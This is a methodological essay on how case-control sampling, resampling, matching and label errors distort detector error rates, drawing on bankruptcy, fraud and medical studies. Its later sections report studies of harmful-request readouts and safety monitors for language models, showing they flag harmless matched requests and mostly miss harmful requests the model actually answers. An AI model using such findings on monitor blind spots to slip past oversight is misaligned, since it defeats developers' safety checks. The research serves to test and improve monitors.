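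Precision was also 0.30 in the full group of 1,295 patients, where 271 of the 892 who tested positive had a thrombosis. Biesheuvel and colleagues drew 100 samples at each ratio of controls to cases, and the median precision was 0.30 at every ratio. Thrombosis was fairly common among these patients, at 22%. For a rarer event, each control would represent many more items, so a few extra false alarms in the sample would change the estimate much more.

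Adding controls reduces this problem, but each additional control improves the fitted model less. King and Zeng suggest taking every case and, if controls cost money to collect, seldom more than two to five controls per case. In their example dataset, each of the 303,814 observations is a pair of countries in one year, and 1,042 of these pairs were at war. Five controls per case would mean collecting variables for about 6,250 pairs, 2% of the total. Estimating a very low FPR can take far more controls than that, so a sample large enough for training may be too small for testing.

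### Tests on bankruptcy data

Bankruptcy researchers have argued for decades about how much choice-based samples distort their results. Skogsvik and Skogsvik describe a 1984 study by Zmijewski, who fitted probit models to samples with different shares of bankrupt firms, from 50% down to 4.8%. He tested the models on 41 bankrupt and 800 surviving firms, so 4.9% of the test firms were bankrupt. The model from the 50% sample gave the test firms an average bankruptcy probability of 0.19, about four times too high. The average fell with the training sample's share of bankrupt firms, and at 4.8% it was 0.05, almost exactly right.

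Nobody in this literature seems to dispute that the probabilities are too high, but researchers disagree about classification. Zmijewski concluded that models from less distorted samples also classify more firms correctly. Skogsvik and Skogsvik call this conclusion misleading because Zmijewski used a threshold of 0.5 for every model. For a model trained on equal numbers of bankrupt and surviving firms, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a population probability of only 4.9%, so the model flags far too many firms. A threshold of about 0.95 would have been equivalent to 0.5 in the population. Gruszczyński summarizes Zmijewski's study as finding no apparent effect on overall classification rates, which is hard to reconcile with the passage that Skogsvik and Skogsvik quote from it.

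Skogsvik and Skogsvik are right that the fixed threshold produces this pattern by itself. They also say that the other models should have reached about the same error rate after correction, but they infer this from the algebra without refitting the models. The algebra shows that correcting one model's probabilities does not change its ranking. Models fitted to different samples have different coefficients, so their rankings could differ.

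Platt and Platt (2002), in *Predicting corporate financial distress*, tested the bias on suppliers to a large car manufacturer, some of them in financial distress but not yet bankrupt. They divided their dataset into smaller samples in which the distressed and healthy groups were closer to equal in size. They confirmed a bias statistically and found that it affected the estimated classification rates. Because all the samples came from one dataset covering one industry, this is a cleaner test than comparing separate studies. But the more balanced samples were also smaller than the full dataset, which by itself makes any model less reliable.

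These results don't necessarily contradict Skogsvik and Skogsvik. Classification rates depend on the threshold as well as the ranking, so they would change at a fixed threshold even if every sample produced the same ranking. *More than a Dummy*, a study of private firms in financial distress, also finds that matched-pair sampling overstates accuracy, but matched pairs combine the effects of balancing and matching.

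*Financial Distress Modelling Revisited* (Watson, 1999) shows how easily the effect of changing the threshold can be mistaken for an effect of the correction. Watson fitted a logistic regression to 137 failed companies and 1,276 others from the London Stock Exchange, and tested it on 29 later failures and 1,152 survivors. He compared uncorrected probabilities at a threshold of 0.5 with corrected probabilities at 0.025. The counts below follow from the rates he reports.

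| | Uncorrected, threshold 0.5 | Corrected, threshold 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, of 29 | 6 | 18 |
| False alarms, of 1,152 | 63 | 226 |
| Accuracy | 92.7% | 79.9% |

The whole difference between the two columns comes from lowering the threshold, although Watson concludes that the correction matters too. His correction subtracts 2.05 from every company's log odds, so it doesn't change their ranking. A threshold of 0.025 after the correction flags the same companies as a threshold of about 0.17 before it.

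He also reports a cost saving of 45% if a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm. He calculated this by adding up error rates, which treats failures and survivors as equally common. But on his own test data, the change nearly doubles the cost. If a false alarm costs 1, the 23 misses and 63 false alarms in the first column cost 132, and the 11 misses and 226 false alarms in the second cost 259.

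Choice-based samples seem to do less harm when the aim is only to find out which financial ratios matter. Skogsvik and Skogsvik cite Zmijewski and a later study by Bergström and colleagues, which found that the share of bankrupt firms in the sample mostly doesn't affect significance tests on the coefficients, at least when the sample has 40 or more bankrupt firms.

### Oversampling, undersampling and synthetic cases

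Machine learning researchers often change the ratio of cases to controls after collecting the training data. Undersampling discards controls at random, and oversampling repeats cases. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates artificial cases by interpolating between a real case and similar cases. A variant, Borderline-SMOTE, concentrates on cases close to controls.

Undersampling turns the training data into an ordinary case-control sample. The model's probabilities are then too high, and the same formula corrects them, with s as the share of cases after resampling. Repeating every case the same number of times shifts the probabilities of a logistic regression in the same way. But the copies contain no new information, and a more flexible model may memorize them.

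Synthetic cases are harder to correct for. SMOTE adds artificial cases between real ones, which changes how common each combination of variables is among the cases. The likelihood ratio in the derivation then differs between the sample and the population, so the formula is only approximate. It is safer to compare the model's probabilities with outcomes in separate data that kept the natural share of cases.

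Resampling can also look more useful than it is, because at a fixed threshold it has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, a well-fitted model trained on balanced data flags every item whose population probability is above π. A model trained on the original data would flag roughly the same items at a threshold of π. To show that resampling helps, a researcher has to compare the models at the same FPR or with a measure that covers all thresholds.

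In *Borderline Cases*, Sabovcikova and Werner (2025) compared six resampling methods for logistic regression on 90,006 firm-years of US companies, of which fewer than 1% were fraudulent. Borderline-SMOTE did best, with a true positive rate of 77.3% and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.71, and significantly outperformed the model without resampling. They conclude that Borderline-SMOTE can detect fraud without too many false alarms.

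An AUPRC of 0.71, roughly an average precision of 71%, is surprisingly high for fraud this rare. Dechow and colleagues had a similar TPR on their hold-out data, but a precision of only 1.15%. The AUPRC is a huge improvement if the test data kept the natural share of fraud. If the test data were balanced, the result would be modest, because random scores would already give an AUPRC of 0.5. A reader should check the share of fraud in the test data before relying on the figure.

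A researcher who resamples the data before splitting off the test set can balance the test set by accident. Suppose someone includes each of the 20 cases in the invented population 49 times, to get 980 cases and 980 controls, then sets aside a random fifth for testing. Almost every case in the test set will have copies in the training set. A model that had memorized the 20 firm-years would catch nearly all the test cases but might catch none in new data.

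SMOTE causes a similar leak, because an artificial case in the test set may lie between two real cases in the training set. Undersampling before the split doesn't leak anything, but it leaves too few controls in the test set, which inflates precision. Splitting first and resampling only the training data avoids all of these problems. KDnuggets' *Resampling Imbalanced Data and Its Limits* (2020) follows this order for card fraud, setting aside 20% of the transactions before it oversamples or undersamples the rest.

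### What the correction depends on

Prior correction and weighting both require π or the sampling fractions, and the result is sensitive to the values used. Gruszczyński lists 2017 company failure rates for 19 European countries, ranging from 0.1% in Poland to 1.6% in Hungary. The table shows what a score from a 1:1 sample would mean at failure rates of 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.6%.

| Score from a 1:1 sample | π = 0.1% | π = 0.4% | π = 1.6% |
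|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 0.90 | 0.9% | 3.5% | 12.8% |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 28.4% | 61.7% |

The value of π also depends on which population the researcher chooses. Watson's correction implies a failure rate of 1.4%, from 137 failures among about 10,000 company-years with complete data. But he had first identified 255 failures, and companies listed on the exchange accounted for 28,322 company-years over the same period, which gives a rate of 0.9%. Using that rate would lower most of his corrected probabilities by about a third.

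For accounting fraud, nobody knows π, because some frauds never come to light. An estimate of π based on enforcement releases counts only the misstatements that the authorities find, so it understates the probability of a misstatement. King and Zeng have adapted their methods for cases where π is known only to lie within a range. A simpler option is to make the correction twice, with the lowest and highest plausible values of π, and report both results.

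The cases and controls must also be random draws from their groups, or include the whole group. King and Zeng describe a study that takes its liver cancer patients from a local hospital and its controls from the whole US population. Besides having cancer, the patients differ from the controls in having sought medical care and found the right specialist. Adjusting the intercept cannot separate these differences. Drawing the controls from people who took the same liver cancer test and turned out to be healthy would solve the problem, but the results would apply only to people who get tested.

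Watson's controls have a similar flaw. He took companies that were still listed in 1991 and traced them back to earlier years, so a company that left the exchange in 1986 because of a takeover could not be a control. Matching deliberately breaks the requirement, so knowing π is not enough to recover the population's probabilities.

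## What matching controls to cases does to error rates

Balancing a sample doesn't change the TPR or FPR, but matching changes the FPR because matched controls differ from most controls in the population. A detector may flag them more or less often than other controls.

### An example with large and small firms

Suppose a population has 100,000 firm-years. Large firms account for 10% of them and commit fraud in 2% of their firm-years. Small firms account for the other 90% and commit fraud in 0.2% of theirs. A detector with a single threshold catches 80% of the frauds at large firms and 50% of those at small firms. Its false positive rate is 30% for large firms and 5% for small ones.

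| | Large firms | Small firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 180 | 380 |
| Cases flagged | 160 | 90 | 250 |
| Controls | 9,800 | 89,820 | 99,620 |
| Controls flagged | 2,940 | 4,491 | 7,431 |

Over all firms, the TPR is 66%, the FPR is 7.5% and the precision is 3.3%.

A researcher now matches each of the 380 cases to a random control of the same size. The detector flags on average 60 of the 200 large controls and 9 of the 180 small ones, for an FPR of 69 in 380, or 18.2%. Large firms are 53% of these controls but only 10% of the controls in the population, so the sample heavily overweights the firms that the detector is more likely to flag falsely.

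The precision in this 1:1 sample is 78%, but the real figure is 3.3%. Correcting only for prevalence, by putting the true value of 0.38% into the precision formula, gives 1.4%, which is less than half the real figure.

With the two FPRs swapped, the detector flags 5% of honest large firms and 30% of honest small ones. The population FPR becomes 27.5%, but the matched sample gives 16.8%. Correcting for prevalence then gives a precision of 1.5%, while the true precision is 0.9%.

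Both results follow from the way the two FPRs average over strata, where a stratum is a group of items with the same values on the matching variables:

population FPR = sum over strata of (share of controls in the stratum × FPR in the stratum)

matched FPR = sum over strata of (share of cases in the stratum × FPR in the stratum)

Matching overstates the FPR if the detector raises false alarms more often in the strata where cases are concentrated, and understates it if the detector raises them less often there. It doesn't bias the FPR if the rate is the same in every stratum, or if cases and controls were spread over the strata in the same way before matching. The TPR stays correct because the researcher didn't select the cases.

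Overstatement is probably more common for a detector trained on unmatched data. Such a detector can learn to associate the features of large firms with fraud, and will then give honest large firms high scores too. For a detector trained on matched data, the direction of the bias is harder to guess. In either case, a matched sample measures how well the detector separates cases from controls with similar values of the matching variables, which may not be what the user needs.

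Fraud researchers sometimes combine matched controls with a population prevalence. In *How Test Power Impacts Research Relevance*, Feng, Shan and Taylor (2017) built a score for overstated earnings from accruals and warning signs such as changes in inventory and bad debt reserves. They matched each manipulator with five controls on industry, size and period, then looked for the threshold with the lowest expected cost, assuming that between 1% and 4% of financial reports are fraudulent. That assumption accounts for how rare fraud is. But if the false alarm rate in the calculation comes from the matched controls, that rate applies to firms that resemble manipulators, and the best threshold for firms at large could be higher or lower.

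### Covariate-adjusted ROC curves

Medical statisticians have studied this problem in more depth than fraud researchers because they often match patients on age and sex. They call a variable such as age, or firm size in the example, a covariate. A covariate-specific ROC curve is the ordinary ROC curve for one stratum, such as large firms.

Janes and Pepe (2006), in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted ROC Curve*, combine these curves into one. They give each stratum its own threshold, chosen so that the FPR is the same value, t, in all of them. They then average the TPRs, weighting each stratum by its share of the cases:

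adjusted TPR at t = sum over strata of (share of cases in the stratum × TPR in the stratum when its FPR is t)

The area under this covariate-adjusted curve is the probability that a random case scores higher than a random control from the same stratum. Matching doesn't affect the curve, because matched controls are still random draws within their stratum.

Plotting the ordinary ROC curve from a matched sample gives a different and usually worse result. The ordinary curve applies one threshold to everyone. In the matched sample, size doesn't help predict fraud, because half of each size group is cases, but it still raises or lowers scores, which adds noise. Janes and Pepe report that the unadjusted curve from a matched study is biased downwards. In an unmatched sample, it can instead overstate the test's accuracy. Their example is PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Men with the cancer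 tend to be older, and older men tend to have higher PSA levels anyway, so the ordinary curve includes some accuracy that a doctor could have got from age alone.

The invented firms show both effects. Suppose that within each size group, the scores of cases and controls follow bell curves of equal width. In the population, the single threshold gives a TPR of 66% at an FPR of 7.5%. The adjusted curve has a TPR of only 52% at that FPR, and the other 14 points come from size. In the matched sample, the same threshold gives a TPR of 66% at an FPR of 18.2%, where the adjusted curve has a TPR of 72%.

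The adjusted curve doesn't predict how a detector will perform for a user who applies one threshold to every case. An auditor who set separate thresholds for large and small firms, so that both had an FPR of 7.5%, would catch 52% of the frauds, while a single threshold would catch 66% with the same number of false alarms. There may still be good reasons to use separate thresholds. With PSA, a common threshold gives older men a much higher FPR than younger ones, and Janes and Pepe suggest age-specific thresholds to control this.

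When the covariate has only a few values, one can estimate the curve by sorting controls into strata and counting. A continuous covariate such as age requires a model of how the controls' scores depend on it. *Estimating the receiver operating characteristic curve in studies that match controls* (Fan, Pepe and Seymour, 2013) offers a simple estimator that came close to the more complicated existing one in simulated data. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) takes a more flexible approach.

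### Getting back to the population

A researcher who knows how the matching variables are distributed in the population can recover the population FPR from a matched sample. In the example, the 200 large controls represent 9,800 firm-years, or 49 each, and the 180 small controls represent 89,820, or 499 each. The detector flags 60 large controls and 9 small ones, so the weighted count is 60 × 49 + 9 × 499 = 7,431, which is the true number of false alarms. Using this count gives the correct precision of 3.3%.

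Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, tested this kind of weighting on data from 4,377 Dutch women, 163 of whom developed breast cancer within ten years. They used BOADICEA, a model that predicts the disease from genetic and other risk factors. They drew 100 nested samples with one control per case, then repeated this with controls matched on the model's non-genetic risk estimate. Their main measure was the C-index, which is similar to the AUROC but is used for data in which the time of the event matters.

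The C-index was 0.65 for all the women in the cohort. Without weights, it was 0.61 even in the unmatched samples, and the bias was larger in the samples matched on risk. With weights, the estimates of the C-index, TPR, specificity and precision were close to the full-cohort figures under both designs.

Unlike the AUROC, the C-index depends on the share of cases, because it also compares women who both developed cancer, but at different times. This could explain why it fell to 0.61 without any matching. Such pairs are about 2% of the total in the full cohort and about a third in a 1:1 sample, and a model that can't tell early cancers from late ones will get roughly half of them wrong. That alone would lower the C-index from 0.65 to about 0.60. The sampling also favored controls with long follow-up, which is another reason to use the weights.

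Weighting cannot estimate the detector's FPR in an industry with no cases in the sample, because a sample matched on industry has no controls from it either. The weights can also be very uneven, such as 49 and 499 in the example, which makes the estimate less precise. Weighting also requires the population distribution of the matching variables. *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2012) says this information must supplement any matched study that aims to measure performance in the population. This is less of an obstacle for fraud than it might be in medicine, because a researcher who picks controls from a database such as Compustat already has the industry, size and year of every firm in it.

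### Why matched pairs give no probabilities

Researchers often fit models to matched pairs with conditional logistic regression. For a firm in pair i with financial ratio x, the model is

log odds of fraud = αᵢ + βx

where the intercept αᵢ stands for everything that the two firms in the pair share, such as industry, size and year. Every new pair brings a new intercept. Arifin, in *Multinomial logistic regression*, points out that a sample of n pairs with p variables therefore has n + p numbers to estimate from only 2n observations. Estimating them all by ordinary logistic regression goes badly wrong. According to the documentation for matchatr, a software package for matched studies, the estimated odds ratio in 1:1 data approaches the square of the true one, so a variable that triples the odds of fraud would appear to multiply them by nine.

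Conditional logistic regression avoids this by using the fact that each pair has exactly one case. Given that, the probability that the case is firm 1 and not firm 2 is

exp(αᵢ + βx₁) / [exp(αᵢ + βx₁) + exp(αᵢ + βx₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(x₁ − x₂))]

The intercept αᵢ cancels, and the fitting procedure chooses the β that makes the observed cases most likely. This gives a sound estimate of β but not of any αᵢ. The software output has no intercept, as the textbook chapter *Conditional logistic regression for matched case-control data* notes. It also has no coefficient for industry or size, since these are the same for both firms in a pair.

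Without an intercept, the model can't give the probability that a firm committed fraud. Suppose β(x₁ − x₂) is 1. The formula gives firm 1 a 73% chance of being the fraudulent one of the two, because its odds are 2.7 times those of firm 2. The result would be the same whether the two firms' probabilities of fraud were 0.27% and 0.10% or 23% and 10%, so 73% can't be read as firm 1's own probability of fraud.

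An ordinary logistic regression with size as a variable does have an intercept, but the prior correction can't fix its probabilities, because it divides every firm's odds by the same number. In the invented matched sample, half the firms of each size are cases, so the model's estimates don't reflect that fraud is ten times as common at large firms. If the model gives a firm a 90% chance of fraud, the prior correction, with π at 0.38%, lowers this to 3.3% whatever the firm's size. The correct probability is 15.5% for a large firm, whose odds should be divided by 49, and 1.8% for a small one, whose odds should be divided by 499.

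### The case for matching

Despite these complications, researchers test detectors on matched samples mainly because a detector can score well on an unmatched sample by using trivial differences between cases and controls.

A detector that flags every large firm and no small ones would catch 53% of frauds in the invented population, with an FPR of only 10% and an AUROC of 0.71, without using any accounting data. In the size-matched sample, it would flag 53% of the cases and 53% of the controls, and its AUROC would be 0.50. The detector adds nothing for a regulator who already knows that large firms commit more fraud, but only the matched test shows this.

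In a less extreme example from Janes and Pepe, a test and a covariate each separate cases from controls well but are closely correlated. With the means and correlation they use, the test alone has an AUROC of about 0.86, but only about 0.60 among people with the same value of the covariate.

Matching also puts controls where they are most useful for this comparison. A random sample of 380 controls from the invented population would include only about 37 large firms to compare with the 200 cases at large firms. *Matching in studies of classification accuracy* (Janes and Pepe, 2008) finds that matching is in many settings the most efficient way to sample on a covariate. In the simulations in *Estimating improvement in prediction with matched case control designs* (Bansal and Pepe, 2013), matching improved precision for most measures but reduced it for some. The gain was smaller with more controls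 per case.

A matched sample is much worse at showing how much a detector adds. Size alone has an AUROC of 0.50 in the matched data, so any useful detector looks like a big improvement, but in the population the detector would have to beat 0.71. In the studies that Fan, Feng and colleagues examined, matching made a new medical test look worse on its own but exaggerated the benefit of adding it to known risk factors by a factor of two to ten, and sometimes reversed the ranking of two tests. In the breast cancer data, matching understated the benefit. The genetic part of the model raised the C-index by 10 points in the full cohort but by only 4 in the unweighted samples matched on risk. So it isn't safe to assume the error goes in one direction and adjust for it by eye.

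Matching can also remove more differences between cases and controls than the researcher intended. *The Search for Clinically Useful Biomarkers of Complex Disease* warns that matching makes controls resemble cases on everything correlated with the matching variable, so a valid test can look weak. For example, if large firms have more subsidiaries, matching on size hides much of what a detector could learn from the number of subsidiaries, even if the frauds were carried out through complicated group structures.

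Testing on both the full set of records and a matched sample is often sensible. *Evaluation of a prediction model for colorectal cancer* assessed a risk score on a very large set of patient records, then again with 100 controls per case, matched on sex, age and year because the people with cancer were expected to be older. The full records better indicate how the score would perform in a clinic, and the matched comparison shows how much of that performance comes from something other than age and sex.

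### Matched requests to language models

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, July 2026) used matching to test detectors meant to recognize harmful requests from a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. Each detector, or readout, turns the activations into a single score. If the score worked well, a developer could use it to block harmful requests.

Schwarz built one readout for each of five language models, using 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and 100 ordinary ones from the Alpaca collection. He set each threshold so that the readout would catch about 95% of another 100 harmful requests. He then tested the readouts on 320 new AdvBench requests and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that can look unsafe.

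For the matched test, language models drafted pairs of requests on the same topic and in a similar form. One request in each pair was for help with something harmful, and the other was for help with legitimate work. A pair might consist of a request to adapt a malicious program for an attack and a request to analyze that program after an attack. Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand. His main set has 70 pairs, and he applied the readouts and thresholds to it unchanged.

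| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched test | Pairs in the right order, of 70 | Harmful requests flagged, of 70 | Harmless requests flagged, of 70 | XSTest prompts flagged, of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 | 70 | 68 | 1 |
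| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 | 66 | 48 | 0 |

The readouts look almost perfect on the broad test. On the matched test, they still catch nearly every harmful request, but they also flag 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Three other kinds of classifier, trained on the same data, flagged at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

The share of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher corresponds to the area under a covariate-adjusted ROC curve, with each pair as its own stratum. For Llama this share is 83%, well above the AUROC of 0.70, which compares requests across pairs. The level of both scores therefore varies a lot from pair to pair, and no single threshold suits all pairs. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using other matched pairs, the readouts' balanced accuracy was only 67% to 77%.

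In his most telling comparison, two classifiers used only the frequencies of words or short strings of letters, not activations. They reached AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test, so a detector can score well on that test from vocabulary alone. On the matched pairs they fell to 0.535 and 0.567, close to chance. A developer with only the broad results would have had little reason to suspect that an AUROC of 0.99 was so easy to get.

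Activation classifiers trained on matched pairs reached AUROCs of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs they hadn't seen, so activations may contain the necessary information. But a classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.955 when trained the same way, which means the pairs still differ in wording, and it is unclear how much the activations contribute. Matching also may not explain the whole drop, because the broad test used existing collections while the matched requests were synthetic, so the style of the text changed along with the topic. An automated judge found that the two requests shared a topic in 93% of all the study's pairs but had the same form in only 72%, and no second person checked the labels.

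Schwarz says his pairs don't estimate error rates in ordinary traffic. Under the formula for strata, the share of harmless requests flagged depends heavily on the mix of those requests. If 1% of a service's harmless requests resembled the matched ones and the rest resembled XSTest, the Llama readout would flag about 1% of all harmless requests. If 20% resembled the matched ones, as might happen on a service for security analysts or content moderators, it would flag about 20%.

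## Cases and controls that do not represent the population

Weighting can undo the effect of matching because the researcher knows how the matched controls differ from the other non-cases. In many samples, nobody knows how the cases or controls differ from the population. The cases may be unusually easy to spot, some controls may be undiscovered cases, or the test set may contain the same frauds as the training set. Each of these problems distorts the measured TPR or FPR, so using the right prevalence in the precision formula doesn't fix it.

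### Severe cases and healthy controls

An easy way to try a new medical test is to compare patients who are plainly ill with people who are plainly well. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe the two groups in such studies as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". The test then misses fewer cases and raises fewer false alarms than it would among patients whose diagnosis is in doubt. This is called a spectrum effect, a name some researchers prefer to "spectrum bias" because the results are correct for the kind of patients in the study.

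The same thing can happen with fraud. Suppose 30% of frauds are blatant, and a detector catches 95% of those but only 50% of the subtle ones. Its FPR is 2% on the 80% of honest firm-years that look clean, and 30% on the 20% that look odd for innocent reasons, such as a merger. The table compares the detector's results on a sample of blatant frauds and clean-looking controls with its results on the whole population, at a prevalence of 2%.

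| | Blatant frauds, clean controls | All frauds, all controls |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 95% | 63.5% |
| FPR | 2% | 7.6% |
| Precision at π = 2% | 49% | 15% |

Both precision estimates use the correct prevalence, but the sample's is more than three times too high. Weighting by stratum would correct this if the sample included some subtle frauds and some odd-looking controls, but it can't make up for strata that are missing from the sample.

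Pavlou and colleagues cite a 1999 review of 184 diagnostic studies, in which Lijmer and colleagues found that case-control designs overestimated performance threefold compared with cohort designs, which recruit cases and controls together. The figure is easy to misread because it is a ratio of diagnostic odds ratios, not of accuracies. The diagnostic odds ratio combines both kinds of error:

diagnostic odds ratio = [TPR / (1 − TPR)] × [(1 − FPR) / FPR]

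A test with a TPR and a specificity of 80% has a diagnostic odds ratio of 4 × 4, or 16. Tripling this to 48 raises both rates, and therefore accuracy, by seven points to about 87%. An error of that size is still serious for a rare event. At a prevalence of 0.4%, a test with rates of 80% produces 62 false alarms per hit, while one with rates of 87% produces 36.

Failing to enroll every eligible patient in turn is a milder fault, and it had a smaller effect when Rutjes and colleagues analyzed 31 meta-analyses in 2006. Studies with this fault overestimated the diagnostic odds ratio by 50%, which would raise a TPR and specificity of 80% each to 83%. The difference can look much larger in individual comparisons. In a study of consecutive patients, ultrasound scans by emergency clinicians had a TPR of 70% and a specificity of 89% for blood clots in the leg. Studies that chose patients less systematically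 reported a TPR of 100% and specificities of 92% to 100%. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that these studies may have excluded complex cases and ambiguous scans.

Excluding ambiguous results removes the hardest items. In a meta-analysis of CT scans of the coronary arteries, the AUROC was 0.93 when the researchers counted every unreadable result as an error, and 0.96 to 0.99 when they handled these results in other ways. Dropping firm-years or transcripts because labelers disagreed about them probably also raises measured accuracy.

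Case-control designs don't always inflate the results. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, pooled nine studies of a test that detects the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium in spinal samples. When they left out four studies with separate control groups, the TPR rose from 77% to 80% and the specificity fell from 100% to 99%. The diagnostic odds ratio rose from 213 to 280, whereas the review by Lijmer and colleagues would suggest a fall. One possible reason is that patients without tuberculosis have none of the bacterium's DNA to detect, even if they have another spinal disease.

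Ye and colleagues conclude that the control-group studies made no material difference, but the remaining five studies can't rule one out. The 95% confidence interval for their diagnostic odds ratio runs from 69 to 1,130, which includes values as low as a third of the original 213. The rounded specificity figures could also hide a fall from 99.9% to 99%, which would mean ten times as many false alarms.

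For AI safety monitors, the mix of cases depends on the model they protect. A monitor flags harmful requests to a language model, and developers usually measure its TPR on a benchmark of such requests. But the model would refuse many of them anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sent 647 harmful requests from three benchmarks to Gemma-4-31B, eight times each. The model answered only 60 of them even once. More than nine-tenths of the requests used to compute an ordinary TPR would therefore be ones that the model refused every time.

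Karne also tested other versions of the requests. The table shows results for the version that the model answered most often (340 of 647 requests). Each monitor's threshold is set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts. The first four monitors read the text of a request, and the last three read the protected model's activations.

| Monitor | AUROC | TPR, refused requests | TPR, answered requests |
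|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.70 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.85 | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 0.96 | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0.86 | 63% | 55% |
| Linear probe | 0.91 | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | 0.92 | 71% | 22% |
| Latent Guard | 0.83 | 66% | 24% |

Every monitor caught refused requests more often than answered ones, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. For gpt-oss-safeguard the gap was small, and the confidence interval for the ratio reached down to 1.0. The attention probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but missed almost four in five of the requests the model answered. Karne attributes this pattern to the monitors and the model relying on similar signs of harm, so that they tend to miss the same requests. Combining two monitors helped little for the same reason.

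This is a single-author preprint, although Karne reports that the main results also hold for a second model, Qwen3-32B. Flagging a refused request can also be useful, for example to identify a user likely to try again. But a developer who wants to prevent harmful answers needs the last column, and a benchmark of mostly refused requests measures something closer to the column before it.

### Cases that nobody caught

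Because Dechow and colleagues took their cases from enforcement releases, any misstatement the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) missed is labeled a control in their data. They therefore describe their analysis as a joint test of misstating accounts and receiving an enforcement action. Their model can't be tested on misstatements the SEC never found.

The frauds that the SEC found are probably not typical. Its budget is limited, so it pursues firms where the evidence is strong, many of which have already restated their earnings or been exposed in the press. It may also prefer cases where the share price collapsed, because the losses are easier to identify. The largest tenth of firms by market value account for 14.7% of the misstating firms, and the smallest tenth for 5.1%. Large firms may misstate more often, but the SEC also reviews them more regularly, and analysts and journalists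 watch them more closely. A detector trained on these labels could partly be learning which firms get investigated.

Dechow and colleagues think selection is unlikely to explain all their findings, because cases reach the SEC from many sources besides its own reviews. Having several sources reduces the worry about the SEC's preferences but doesn't remove the selection problem, because tips and press reports are also more likely to concern large, well-known firms.

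Suppose 1,200 of 100,000 firm-years contain a misstatement, and the regulator finds 400 of them. This one-third share is an assumption. A detector flags 60% of the 400 known cases and 10% of the 98,800 firm-years without a misstatement. The table shows how the error rates change if it flags 60%, 20% or 10% of the 800 undiscovered cases.

| | Flags 60% of undiscovered cases | Flags 20% | Flags 10% |
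|---|---|---|---|
| Measured TPR | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| True TPR | 60% | 33% | 27% |
| Measured FPR | 10.4% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| True FPR | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Measured precision | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| True precision | 6.8% | 3.9% | 3.1% |

The measured figures are almost the same in all three columns, but the true TPR ranges from 27% to 60%. A researcher who has only the measured figures can't tell which column applies. Measured precision is too low in every column, because the undiscovered cases that the detector flags count as false alarms. The measured TPR is too high if the detector also tends to miss the frauds that the regulator missed, which seems likely when both rely on the same warning signs.

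Using the true prevalence doesn't solve this. With π at 1.2% and the measured TPR and FPR, the precision formula gives 6.5% for the first column, which is nearly right, but 6.8% for the last column, which is more than twice the true figure.

At this threshold the FPR hardly changes, because undiscovered cases are less than 1% of the apparent controls. At a strict threshold it can change a lot. Suppose the detector flags 20% of all misstatements, discovered or not, and only 0.1% of honest firm-years. It wrongly flags 99 honest firm-years, but the 160 undiscovered misstatements it flags are also counted as false alarms. The measured FPR is then 0.26% instead of 0.1%, and the measured precision is 24% instead of 71%. Label errors therefore distort these measurements most for a detector whose highest scores are usually right.

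Investigating some of the flagged controls would show how many are cases. But unless investigators also check a sample of the unflagged firm-years, they will find new cases only among the flagged ones, and the estimated TPR will be too high. Pavlou and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where doctors may order the definitive test only for patients who tested positive on the new one.

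Dechow and colleagues considered broader sources of labels. One was a government database of about 2,309 restatements from 1997 to 2005, but many of these corrected honest or trivial mistakes. Another was shareholder lawsuits, which often follow a sharp fall in the share price even without clear evidence of a misstatement. Using either source would probably have added some frauds that the SEC missed, but also labeled some honest firms as cases.

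Even a famous fraud can be hard to label. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, says it is not clear that Enron was the subject of an enforcement release, because he found none against the company or its two most prominent executives. Dechow and colleagues, however, count 24 releases for Enron, more than for any other firm.

The tuberculosis studies show how much the choice of labels can change a real test's results. Laboratories can confirm tuberculosis by culturing the bacterium, but this often fails when a sample contains few bacteria. In the nine studies that diagnosed patients clinically or from a combination of evidence, the DNA test had a TPR of 77% and a specificity of 100%. In six studies that relied on culture, the TPR was 94% and the specificity was 62%.

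Ye and colleagues attribute the low specificity to patients who had tuberculosis but a negative culture. These patients counted as controls, and the DNA test correctly flagged many of them. The TPR probably rose because patients with a positive culture tend to have more bacteria, which also makes their tuberculosis easier for the DNA test to detect. The two groups share only some of their studies, so the labels may not account for the whole difference. But an earlier meta-analysis found nearly the same gap, with a specificity of 99% against combined evidence and 64% against culture.

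### Labels for deception by AI systems

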